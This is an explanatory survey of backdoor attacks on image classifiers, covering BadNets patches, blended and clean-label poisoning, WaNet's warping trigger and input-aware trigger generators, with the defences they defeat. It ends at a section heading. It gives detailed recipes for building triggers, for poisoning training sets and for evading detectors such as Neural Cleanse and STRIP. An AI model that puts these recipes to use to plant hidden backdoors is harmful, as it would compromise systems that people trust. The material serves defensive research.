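# Designed Triggers in Backdoor Attacks: What They Cost and What Training Access They Assume

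## Backdoors, triggers and what an attacker can reach

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, models that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. A typical example is a face-recognition lock that admits authorised staff, but also anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses.

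Research on backdoor attacks dates from 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg pointed out in *BadNets* that training a large network costs so much that many users hand the job to a cloud service or download a trained model. Whoever trains the model can add behaviour that the user did not ask for. From about 2020, much of the work focused on triggers that people cannot see, and it usually assumed that the attacker trains the victim's model.

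### The definition

Let f be the classifier, x a clean image and y its correct label. The trigger function T is the rule that turns x into a triggered image T(x), and c(y) is the target label, the answer the attacker wants for that image. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, give the two conditions that a backdoored model should meet for any clean image (they write B where T stands here):

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = c(y)

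The first condition keeps the model in use, and the second defines the attack. In the most common version, all-to-one, c returns the same label for every image. In the all-to-all version, c(y) = y + 1, so a 3 with the trigger is classified as a 4, and the last class wraps around to the first.

No real model meets both conditions on every image, so researchers measure how close it comes. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the backdoored model classifies correctly. It means little without comparison to a model trained without the backdoor, which also makes mistakes. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns the target label. Careful evaluators leave out images that already belong to the target class, since those could count as successes even if the trigger had no effect. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker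 has altered. It measures both the attacker's effort and the risk that somebody will notice an altered example.

### A white square in the corner

Gu and colleagues stamped a fixed pattern on copies of randomly chosen training images, changed the copies' labels, and trained on the enlarged set. Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, and the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Across all 90 pairings of true digit and target digit, the error on triggered images never exceeded 0.09%, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

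The next experiment used American traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

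Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, took 8,000 training images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. At a poisoning rate of 5%, they chose 400 images from the nine classes other than the target, painted a 3×3 white square in the bottom right corner of each, and relabelled them all as class 0. So T turns nine of the 784 pixels white, and c(y) = 0 for every y.

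Of their 2,000 test images, 1,800 belonged to the other nine classes. With the square added, a logistic regression model put 1,740 of those 1,800 into class 0, an attack success rate of 96.67%. On the clean test set the same model made 13 more mistakes than its honest twin. Results at the 5% rate for all three of their models were these:

| Data and model | Clean accuracy, honest training | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
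|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.80% | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 82.30% | 96.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 76.15% | 99.28% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.55% | 99.22% |

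Khan and Abusaqer also gave 5% of the MNIST images random wrong labels with no trigger. This lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.4 points, whereas the same number of wrong labels tied to a white square did not lower it at all. Someone monitoring only accuracy would have noticed the random errors but missed the backdoor. The results show how little a basic backdoor needs, though they come from classical models, which are far simpler than the neural networks in the rest of the literature, and the trigger is plainly visible.

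In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) spread the trigger over the whole picture by blending a pattern k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into each image at a ratio α, so that T(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x. A small α keeps the pattern faint in the training set, and a larger α at attack time makes the attack more reliable. Adding 115 poisoned images to a training set of about 600,000 could bring the attack's success rate above 80%.

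### Dirty labels and clean labels

Stamping and blending, as described so far, are both dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples to the target. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that this requires some control over the labelling. The wrong labels are also evidence that a reviewer can find without noticing the trigger, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, even if the reviewer overlooks the yellow square on it.

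Clean-label poisoning removes that evidence. The attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Barni, Kallas and Tondi showed in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) that this can work on digits and traffic signs. But Li, Ma and colleagues report in *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) that the attack required poisoning more than 30% of the target class's training images, and more than 40% for a satisfactory success rate.

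If a picture of a dog is labeled "dog", a model can learn the label from the ears and muzzle without relying on a white square added as a trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) therefore slightly altered the poisoned images to make their natural features harder to learn from than the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still ranks clean-label poisons among the most troublesome, because checking the labels against the images reveals no errors.

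### Why visible patches lost favour

People could usually spot patched and blended triggers when Nguyen and Tran tested them. Nguyen and Tran explained to 40 volunteers how each attack worked, then showed them a mixture of clean and triggered traffic signs. The volunteers mistook only 8.7% of the patched images and 1.4% of the blended ones for genuine. The explanation made the task easier than real inspection, where nobody tells the inspector which attack to expect. Visibility matters most where somebody reviews the training data. It matters less once a model is running because, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) observe in *STRIP*, deployed classifiers usually work with no person looking at the inputs.

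A trigger that works on every image also gives the model a shortcut from every class to the target label, and a defender can look for this shortcut without having seen the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) does this by searching, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to clean images of all other classes. The search minimises the classification error towards the label plus a penalty on the patch's size. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the defender treats that label as the attacker's target and the patch as a reconstruction of the trigger.

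Wang and colleagues tested this method on six backdoored models. On their measure of how far the smallest patch stands out, where 2 is the alarm threshold, all six scored above 3 and the clean versions of the same models scored below 2. In the four models with BadNets-style patches, the reconstructed patch looked roughly like the original and was in the same place. The method also raised false alarms, including for 23 of the 1,283 labels in a face-recognition model.

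STRIP checks each incoming image for a trigger by overlaying other images on it and comparing the model's predictions. The predictions vary if the image is clean, but stay on the target label if it carries a trigger that works on any image. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 produced varied predictions, while the same 8 with a square in the corner was classified as the target digit every time.

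*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on a finding in *BadNets* that some neurons fire only when the trigger is present. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the least active neurons, and then retrains briefly on clean data. The retraining is needed because an attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in the same neurons the model uses for clean inputs. In the best case, the two steps together cut the attack success rate to 0% with a 0.4% loss in clean accuracy.

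Each defence relies on some property of the BadNets patch. Neural Cleanse needs the trigger to be small and the same for all images, STRIP needs it to keep working when another image is overlaid on the input, and Fine-Pruning works best when the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs do not. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, argued that the uniform pattern made earlier attacks easy to detect and undo, so they used sample-specific triggers, which differ from one image to the next.

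Even after reconstructing a trigger, a defender may not have removed the backdoor. Chen and colleagues wanted only the right key, such as a particular pair of glasses, to activate their backdoor. But Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that other patterns can activate a backdoor too. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance level, patterns that they computed still produced the target label more than 90% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence, because computed patterns can also fool models without a backdoor, so they also checked whether their patterns shifted the model's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger had.

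### Five kinds of access

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants, and what the defender can do. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the American standards institute, separates an attacker's capabilities from the attacker's knowledge. This distinction matters because someone may be able to change the training data without knowing which network will learn from it. Five kinds of access cover most of the literature on backdoors.

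Training control gives the attacker the most access. A company without the hardware to train a network sends its images and a description of the network to a cloud service, which returns trained parameters. In the setup Gu and colleagues describe, the customer accepts the model only if it reaches an agreed accuracy on held-back images. As long as the model passes that check, an attacker running the service can do anything, including adding examples, changing the learning rate or batch size, and setting parameters by hand.

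An attacker with data-only access can alter some training examples, while the victim controls everything else about training. Chen and colleagues consider an insider on the team that collects a firm's face photographs, who secretly adds between five and a few tens of pictures. This attacker does not know the network's architecture and sees none of the other training data. An outsider who uploads a poisoned dataset to a public repository for others to train on has the same kind of access.

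Label-only access is narrower still. For example, a firm may take its own photographs and pay outsiders to label them, so the outsiders choose the labels but cannot change the images. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) considers crowd-sourced annotation, now the default way to label images. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes one attack that uses this access, in which the attacker picks a feature that some of the images already contain and gives the target label to every image that has it. The feature then serves as the trigger.

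An attacker with weight access gets the model after training. Wang and colleagues mention an attacker who modifies a published model and posts it online as an "improved" version. The attacker does not need the original training data. Li and colleagues describe malware that finds a network's parameters in a running computer's memory and overwrites them.

Any user of a plant-identification app has query-only access, meaning they can submit a photograph and get back a name. They cannot install a backdoor and can only search for inputs that the model already gets wrong, known as adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues class these as bugs in non-malicious models. Adversarial examples are not backdoors under the definition above, because nobody has made the model satisfy the second condition.

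The lines between these kinds of access are not always clear. A customer who downloads a model cannot tell whether the attacker trained it or edited it afterwards. Vassilev, in a NIST presentation, lists control of source code as a separate capability. This is reasonable, because an attacker who adds a malicious line to a widely used training library gains much of the power that control of training would give, on machines the attacker has never seen. Li and colleagues classify that attack as "black-box", while Chen and colleagues use the same term for an attacker who does not know the model's architecture. Labels like "black-box" are therefore a poor guide to what access an attack requires.

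Papers also use "no training access" in two senses. In one, the attacker does not control the training procedure. Chen and colleagues correctly describe their backdoor as working "without touching the training process", but their poisoned photographs still have to get into the training set. In the other sense, the attacker has had no influence of any kind before deployment, which is the position of the app user. The difference matters in practice because, as Li and colleagues note, many organisations train on private data, on their own machines, in a pipeline that only trusted administrators can enter. An attack with no training access in the first sense still needs a way into that pipeline, through an insider or a contaminated source of data, while one in the second sense does not. The kind of access also limits what the defender can do. A firm that trained on poisoned images can search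 them, but a customer who bought a finished model usually has no training set to search.

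## WaNet: a trigger made by bending the image

WaNet, short for warping-based poisoned networks, uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger, as if the image were printed on a rubber sheet and tugged in a few places. Unlike patches and blended patterns, which add content to an image, the warp only moves what is already there. Nguyen and Tran reasoned that people easily spot a foreign object in a picture but rarely notice a small distortion, which a neural network can learn to recognise.

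WaNet rules out simpler distortions, such as rotating or tilting the whole picture, because holding a camera at a different angle produces the same effect. With such a trigger, an ordinary photograph could set off the backdoor by accident.

### Building the warp

The warp depends on a field M, which gives every position in the image a small horizontal and a small vertical displacement. Nguyen and Tran construct it in four steps:

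1. They lay a coarse grid of k × k control points over the image and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point, one per direction.
2. They divide all the numbers by their mean absolute value, which makes the average size 1, and multiply them by a strength s.
3. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image with bicubic interpolation, a standard method of smooth resizing, so that displacements change gradually from one control point to the next.
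4. They clip any displacement that would reach past the border, because sampling from outside the picture would leave a suspicious blank edge.

In one line, with ψ for the division, ↑ for the enlargement and φ for the clipping:

M = φ(↑(ψ(rand[−1,1](k, k, 2)) × s))

The trigger function is then T(x) = W(x, M), where W fills each pixel in the new image with the colour found at the displaced position in the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so W takes a weighted average of the four nearest.

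WaNet applies the same warping field to every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image. For example, sampling a row of grey values 10, 10, 200, 200 a quarter of a pixel to the right changes the second value to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 200 = 57.5 and leaves the others unchanged. A warp therefore alters edges and texture but not flat areas, and no fixed patch of pixel values can reproduce it on every image.

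### How far the pixels move

Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5 in their experiments. A 4 × 4 grid needs 32 random numbers. Numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 have an average size of about 0.5, so the division roughly doubles them and multiplying by s halves them again. The displacements at the control points therefore have an average size of 0.5 in each direction and reach about 1 at most.

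The remaining question is the unit. The paper's text reads as if M were measured in pixels, which would make the average shift half a pixel. Code for the attack gives half of that. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *FeatureRE*, a project on reconstructing triggers, include a WaNet training script that divides the displacements by the image height and adds them to coordinates running from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other. On a 32×32 image, those coordinates span the 31 steps between the first pixel and the last, so one unit equals 15.5 pixels. The average shift in each direction is

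0.5 ÷ 32 × 15.5 ≈ 0.24 pixels

and the largest, at a control point, is about 0.48.

Suppose the random draws for one control point are 0.6 horizontally and −0.3 vertically, and the mean absolute value of all 32 draws is 0.5. Dividing by that mean gives 1.2 and −0.6, and multiplying by the strength, 0.5, gives 0.6 and −0.3. After the script's scaling, the new pixel takes its colour from a point 0.29 pixels to the right and 0.15 pixels up. About 61% of that colour comes from the original pixel, 25% from its right-hand neighbour, 10% from the pixel above and 4% from the pixel diagonally between them. Control points are about ten pixels apart, so adjacent pixels shift by nearly the same amount and shapes stay intact.

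The script divides by the image height, so a given s moves pixels by almost the same distance in an image of any size. A quarter-pixel shift is much smaller relative to a large photograph than to a 32×32 thumbnail.

### Drawn once, then fixed

WaNet's warp is random, although descriptions sometimes call it learned. In their conference slides, Nguyen and Tran call M "a fixed warping field", and the attacker uses the same one in training and in every later attack. The *FeatureRE* script draws the grid before the first training step, lets the optimiser adjust only the classifier's parameters, and saves the grid with the finished model. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) needed backdoored networks to test a detector, and a random seed determines the field in their set-up.

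The choice of random warp hardly affects the results. Nguyen and Tran trained eight networks, each with a different random warp, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy was 94.42% with a spread of 0.08 points, and attack success was 99.40% with a spread of 0.21 points.

WaNet is a clear example of a designed trigger function because people write the rule that alters the image, and training only teaches the classifier to respond to it. With a learned trigger function, such as the one in *LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021), training also adjusts the rule. *LIRA* describes WaNet's triggers as "manually designed". A designed trigger needs no training of its own and exists independently of any model, but somebody has to find settings that work.

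### The noise mode

Nguyen and Tran tried the obvious training method, the BadNets recipe, in which the attacker warps a tenth of the training images, changes their labels to the target and trains as usual. The resulting models had high clean accuracy and high attack success, but they were detected by Neural Cleanse, the defence that searches for an unusually small patch leading to one label. For the target "airplane" on CIFAR-10, a clean model required a large pattern roughly the shape of an airplane, whereas the backdoored model required only some scattered points.

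Nguyen and Tran concluded that the network had learned pixel-level artefacts rather than the warp. This is plausible because sampling between pixels mixes neighbouring colours and leaves slight traces regardless of the warp's shape. In the first version of the attack, every image with such traces had the target label, so the network could fit the labels by detecting the traces alone.

Their remedy, the noise mode, adds distorted images with correct labels. Each training image receives one of three treatments at random:

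| Treatment | Probability | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | unchanged | correct |
| Attack | 10% | warped with M | target |
| Noise | 20% | warped with M plus a random displacement at each pixel | correct |

Distorted images now have the correct label twice as often as the target label, so traces of resampling alone no longer predict the target. With this change, the pattern Neural Cleanse found for "airplane" resembled the one it found for the clean model.

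Nguyen and Tran made the noise images by adding noise to M, which they found more effective than drawing a fresh smooth warp for each image. The images are therefore less varied than the usual summary suggests, which is that images with other warps keep their correct labels. Nguyen and Tran describe the noise as Gaussian, but their formula and the *FeatureRE* script use uniform noise, drawn separately for every pixel from a fixed range. In the script, the noise shifts pixels by up to about half a pixel in each direction, as does the warp itself. The classifier therefore learns to distinguish a smooth warp from a roughened version of the same warp.

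The script's noise test uses images with the same kind of jittered warp as the training. On CIFAR-10, the finished model classified 93.55% of these images correctly, which shows that jitter switches the backdoor off. Nguyen and Tran's slides present the noise mode as guaranteeing that only one warp works, but the test does not show that a different smooth warp, generated the same way as the trigger, would fail to switch the backdoor on.

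### Results on four datasets

Nguyen and Tran tested the attack on MNIST, on CIFAR-10, on German traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB) and on celebrity faces (CelebA), which they sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth. The first three columns of results are for the all-to-one attack:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy on noise images | Attack success rate, all-to-all |
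|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% | 95.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% | 93.36% |
| GTSRB | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% | 98.31% |
| CelebA | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% | 78.58% |

Nguyen and Tran compare the clean accuracy to that of any benign model, but they do not list results for the same networks trained without the backdoor, so the exact loss in accuracy is unknown.

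The drop in the last column is largest for faces, probably because the model often misclassifies them even without the warp. In the all-to-all attack, the target label depends on the true class, so the model must recognise that class first. It classifies only 78.73% of clean CelebA images correctly, which is almost the same as the attack's success rate.

Nguyen and Tran tested whether a shift of a quarter of a pixel would still work as a trigger outside a computer. They displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the recaptured clean images correctly and gave the target label to 96% of the warped ones, so the trigger evidently survives being photographed. But they had warped the images digitally before displaying them, so the test does not show that anyone could bend a real road sign into a working trigger.

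The models also evaded the three defences that had worked well against patches. Neural Cleanse did not flag them on any of the four datasets. Fine-Pruning could not remove the backdoor without a similar loss of clean accuracy. STRIP's overlays disrupt the warp, so the predictions varied as they would for a clean image. All three defences rely on properties of a patch, so these results show little about defences built for other triggers. The Neural Cleanse result is also somewhat uncertain, because Nguyen and Tran warn in their code's notes that its score is unstable and can change between runs.

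### What 40 people noticed

The volunteers who judged patched and blended traffic signs also judged WaNet's. For each method they saw 50 images, 25 genuine signs and a triggered copy of each, and 40 people gave 2,000 answers in all. Nguyen and Tran counted how often they were wrong:

| Trigger | Wrong on triggered images | Wrong on clean images | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
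| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Wavy stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Imitation reflections | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

WaNet is far harder to spot than any of the others, but the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title overstates this. Volunteers caught 61.4% of the warped signs, while guessing would have been wrong half the time. Even though they knew what to look for, they also suspected more than a sixth of the genuine signs, so someone searching a large dataset by eye would get many false alarms.

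The images detected most often included a round sign that was no longer quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. Warping may be easier to notice on traffic signs because people know what shape they should be. It would probably be less noticeable on a frog, but the study did not include images of frogs.

### What the designers had to choose

Nguyen and Tran chose the family of distortions, the grid size, the strength, how to smooth between control points, the shares of attack and noise images, and the kind of noise. The documentation for *attack.Wanet*, BackdoorBench's public implementation, lists separate settings for the grid size, strength, poisoning rate, ratio of noise images, rescaling factor, and limits on random cropping and rotation.

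Nguyen and Tran judged the warp almost invisible when the grid size k was below 6 and the strength s was below 0.75. If either value is too small, however, a warped image looks so much like a clean one that its changed label acts like an ordinary labelling mistake during training, and attack success falls. On CIFAR-10, a comfortable range of values kept the warp hard to see and the attack effective.

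That range did not carry over to larger pictures. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) tested WaNet on 30 classes of ImageNet photographs at 224×224 pixels, with k = 4 and the strength s doubled to 1, and reports an attack success rate of only 6.87%. The scaling described above is a likely explanation, since at s = 1 pixels move by only about half a pixel on average, which is very little in a picture seven times as wide.

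The attack reached 96.22% success only with k = 224. At that setting, every pixel has its own control point, so the warp is not smoothed and neighbouring pixels move independently. The result is hardly a bend and resembles the jitter that the noise mode adds, which may be why turning that mode on reduced attack success to 31.72%. Later papers that report results for "WaNet" on large images may therefore be describing a trigger that shares little with the original except the code.

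### Which parts need control of training

Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who has "total control over the training process" and delivers the finished model to a customer. Their method uses little of this control. It warps images and changes labels, but the network, loss and training schedule are standard. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* makes the same observation and re-implements WaNet as plain data poisoning.

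Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, also applied WaNet to the dataset once, before training, with the original grid size and strength. They were testing a defence for people who train on untrusted data, and altering images during training contradicted that threat model. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) did much the same for another defence in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*. However, the benchmark in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) still produces its warped and noise images during training, as does BackdoorBench.

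An attacker who controls training can choose different images to warp in every batch. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) points out that the network then trains on nearly every image both with and without the trigger. If each image has a 10% chance of being warped in each of 100 passes through the data, the chance that it is never warped is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0027%, which is one or two of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In a dataset poisoned in advance, each image stays either clean or warped throughout, so the network never trains on both versions of it. The noise is also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who controls training can draw new noise each time.

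An outsider also has to get far more altered images into the dataset than the 10% that papers normally give as WaNet's poisoning rate. That rate counts only the relabelled images. The noise images are altered too, which brings the total to 30%, or 15,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. Someone who runs the training can easily alter that many, but it is a lot for someone who contributes pictures to a public collection. The extra images can also hurt the model. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which tests a defence at unusually high poisoning rates, reports that clean accuracy under WaNet dropped once the rate passed 30%. At a rate of 50%, with another 20% of the images used as noise, only 30% of the training set remains untouched.

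Leaving out the noise mode makes the attack less demanding, and it still works on some data. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* used the ImageNet settings, without noise, on a set of 9,051 face photographs and obtained an attack success rate of 98.75%. A repair based on Neural Cleanse lowered it only to 95.09%. So the backdoor can survive that defence without the noise mode, although the trigger in this experiment was not the original smooth warp.

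An attacker's biggest loss from giving up control of training is privacy. WaNet is a dirty-label attack, so a victim who trains the network has thousands of wrongly labelled pictures on disk, such as a frog labelled "airplane", and can watch how the network learns from them. The defence in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* uses this access by first training on the images without their labels. It cut the attack's success rate on the face photographs from 98.75% to zero and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

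## Input-aware attacks: a network that draws a new trigger for each image

WaNet alters images using a hand-designed rule. An attacker can instead train a neural network, called a trigger generator, alongside the classifier to produce the trigger. Two attacks of this kind appeared in 2020, the year before WaNet.

### Triggers drawn from random numbers

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) presents triggers that change in both pattern and position, because most defences of the time looked for one pattern in one place. The simplest attack fills a small square with random pixel values and pastes it at one of a few allowed positions. The attacker can prepare these images in advance, so this attack needs no control of training.

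Their backdoor-generating network, or BaN, replaces the random pixels with learned ones. It is a short stack of layers that takes a list of random numbers and outputs the pixel values of a square. Training repeats four steps:

1. The classifier labels a batch of clean images, and the attacker measures its errors (the clean loss).
2. The generator turns fresh random numbers into triggers, and the attacker pastes them on clean images.
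3. The classifier labels these images, and the attacker measures how far its answers are from the target label (the backdoor loss).
4. The attacker adjusts the classifier to reduce both losses, and the generator to reduce the backdoor loss alone.

BaN's design is adapted from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fakes and a second is trained to detect them. In BaN, both networks are trained towards the same goal. Another version, c-BaN, also takes the desired label as an input, so one generator can produce triggers for every class. On CIFAR-10, the c-BaN model classified 92% of clean images correctly, compared with 92.4% for a model without a backdoor, and its attack success rate was close to 100%.

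Neural Cleanse classified all of these models as clean, but the varying triggers may not be the only reason. Salem and colleagues had put a backdoor into every label, so no single target label stood out from the rest.

BaN's training doesn't reward variety, either. On MNIST its triggers looked much the same until Salem and colleagues added a layer that randomly blanks part of the output. Because each trigger depends on random numbers rather than on the image, it works on any image. Nguyen and Tran saw this as the remaining weakness, because a defender who recovers a candidate trigger can confirm it by pasting it on many clean images.

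### A trigger computed from the image

In Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, the generator g takes the image as input. It is an encoder-decoder, which shrinks the image into a compact set of features and then expands those features back to full size. For CIFAR-10, the encoder halves the resolution three times, from 32×32 to 4×4, and the decoder doubles it three times to return to 32×32. The output is a colour pattern p the same size as the image.

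A mask m determines where the pattern shows. With ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the triggered image is

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − m) + p ⊙ m

Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. Values in between mix the two. If a pixel has brightness 100, the pattern has 240 at that spot, and m is 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 240 = 135.

Nguyen and Tran describe the mask as fixed in advance. In trojanvision, a public library that re-implements the attack, the mask comes from a separate generator, which trains for 25 passes through the data by default. The library also sets the mask density to 0.032. If this is the average mask value, the trigger covers the equivalent of about 33 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

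A generator that takes the image as input can still produce the same trigger for every image. Nguyen and Tran therefore require two properties. Different images must get clearly different triggers (diversity), and a trigger made for one image must not work on another (non-reusability). Non-reusability means that f(B(x, g(x′))) = y for any other image x′, where B pastes a trigger on an image and y is the correct label of x. Training uses a separate mechanism for each property.

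### The diversity loss

For two different images x and x′, the diversity loss is the distance between the images divided by the distance between their triggers:

L_div = ‖x − x′‖ ÷ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Imagine images of only two pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Let x = (0.2, 0.8) and x′ = (0.8, 0.0). They differ by 0.6 in one pixel and 0.8 in the other, so the distance between them is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. If the trigger for x is (0.9, 0.1), the loss depends on the trigger for x′ as follows:

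| Trigger for x′ | Distance between the triggers | Diversity loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.9) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.84, 0.18) | 0.1 | 10 |
| (0.894, 0.108) | 0.01 | 100 |

The loss grows without limit as the two triggers approach each other. Nguyen and Tran add it to the ordinary classification loss with a weight of 1. A ten-class model that is purely guessing has a classification loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, so a generator that draws nearly the same trigger for every image cannot make up for a penalty of 100 by fooling the classifier more reliably.

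Because the image distance is in the numerator, the loss penalizes similar triggers less when the images are also similar. If two photographs are 0.1 apart and their triggers are also 0.1 apart, the loss is only 1.

### Making a trigger useless on other images

The diversity loss compares only the trigger patterns, so the triggers could all look different while the classifier still treated them as one signal, for instance by reacting to any out-of-place speckle of colour. The cross-trigger mode is meant to prevent this.

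Suppose x is a frog, x′ is a truck and the target label is "airplane". In attack mode, the frog carries the trigger made for it and is labeled "airplane". In cross-trigger mode, the frog carries the truck's trigger and keeps the label "frog". Each mode has a 10% chance of being applied to a given image, and the remaining 80% of images are clean. To fit all three kinds of example, the classifier has to respond to a trigger only when it was made for the image carrying it. WaNet's noise mode later served a similar purpose by giving correct labels to images whose warp had noise added.

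Nguyen and Tran removed each component in turn on CIFAR-10. Without the cross-trigger mode, clean accuracy and attack success were unchanged, but the model correctly classified only about 10% of images carrying another image's trigger. Neural Cleanse gave this model a score of 9.43, far above its alarm threshold of 2. Diverse triggers alone did not hide the backdoor, presumably because the classifier had learned something the triggers had in common.

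Training failed when only the diversity loss was removed. The generator produced the same pattern for every image, so the model was trained to label a frog with that pattern as both an airplane and a frog, and accuracy in all three modes stayed at 10%. With both devices removed, the model learned a backdoor but behaved like an ordinary BadNets model.

### Results on three datasets

The attack sends every triggered image to a single target label. Cross-trigger accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when they carry another image's trigger:

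| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.54% | 94.65% | 99.27% |
| Attack success rate | 99.54% | 99.32% | 99.84% |
| Cross-trigger accuracy | 95.25% | 88.16% | 96.80% |

These are results on test images, so the generator had to draw working triggers for pictures that neither network had trained on.

Nguyen and Tran report that their backdoored models match the clean accuracy of models without a backdoor. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report accuracies of 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 98.11% on GTSRB for the same type of classifier trained normally. Comparison with these figures is rough because the training recipes differ, but it shows no sign that the backdoor lowers clean accuracy.

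Non-reusability is weaker than the formula suggests. On CIFAR-10, adding another image's trigger to an image lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, and the model misclassifies nearly one in eight of these images. When Nguyen and Tran raised the share of cross-trigger examples in training from 2.5% to 50%, cross-trigger accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

The triggers are also easy to see. Nguyen and Tran call them unnatural and leave more realistic ones to future work. Wu and colleagues compared triggered images with their originals and describe this trigger as "often highly visible" because the training puts no special constraint on it. A mask can limit how much of the picture the trigger covers, but the generator can change the covered pixels by any amount. *LIRA* later learned its trigger under a limit on visibility.

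### Which defences failed, and which assumptions broke

The trigger differed from image to image, so there was no single small pattern for Neural Cleanse to find, and the backdoored models scored below its alarm threshold on all three datasets.

Each trigger works only on the image it was made for, which also protects it from STRIP. STRIP's overlays change the image, so the trigger no longer matches it and the backdoor doesn't activate. The predictions then vary about as much as a clean model's.

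Nguyen and Tran also tried GradCAM, a tool that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. It highlighted the trigger for BadNets and for Salem and colleagues' attack, but for the input-aware attack the highlighted area spread across the picture. They attribute this to the classifier having to compare the trigger with the image content, which makes both equally important.

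Fine-Pruning and Mode Connectivity also failed. Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that neither defence assumes a fixed trigger, so changing the trigger from image to image does not in itself explain the failures. Clean accuracy was never substantially higher than attack success at any stage of Fine-Pruning. Mode Connectivity uses a small set of clean images to look for a repaired model along a path of parameter settings between two tampered models. A good repair would give the attack a much higher error rate than ordinary classification, but the two rates were never more than 20 points apart. A likely reason for both failures is the one given for GradCAM. If recognising the trigger depends on recognising the picture, the backdoor and the normal task use many of the same parts of the network.

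Simple image processing lowered clean accuracy more than attack success. Light smoothing of the CIFAR-10 images cut clean accuracy from 94.65% to 69.30%, while attack success stayed above 99%. Reducing colour depth to three bits left clean accuracy at 85.81% and attack success at 98.76%.

Nguyen and Tran did not test defences that search the training set, because in their threat model the customer never receives it. Later detectors are also somewhat better at catching input-aware attacks. *Beatrix*, for example, looks for unusual correlations among a model's internal features, and *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) lists it as a detector for both universal and sample-specific triggers.

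### Would adversarial examples do the same job?

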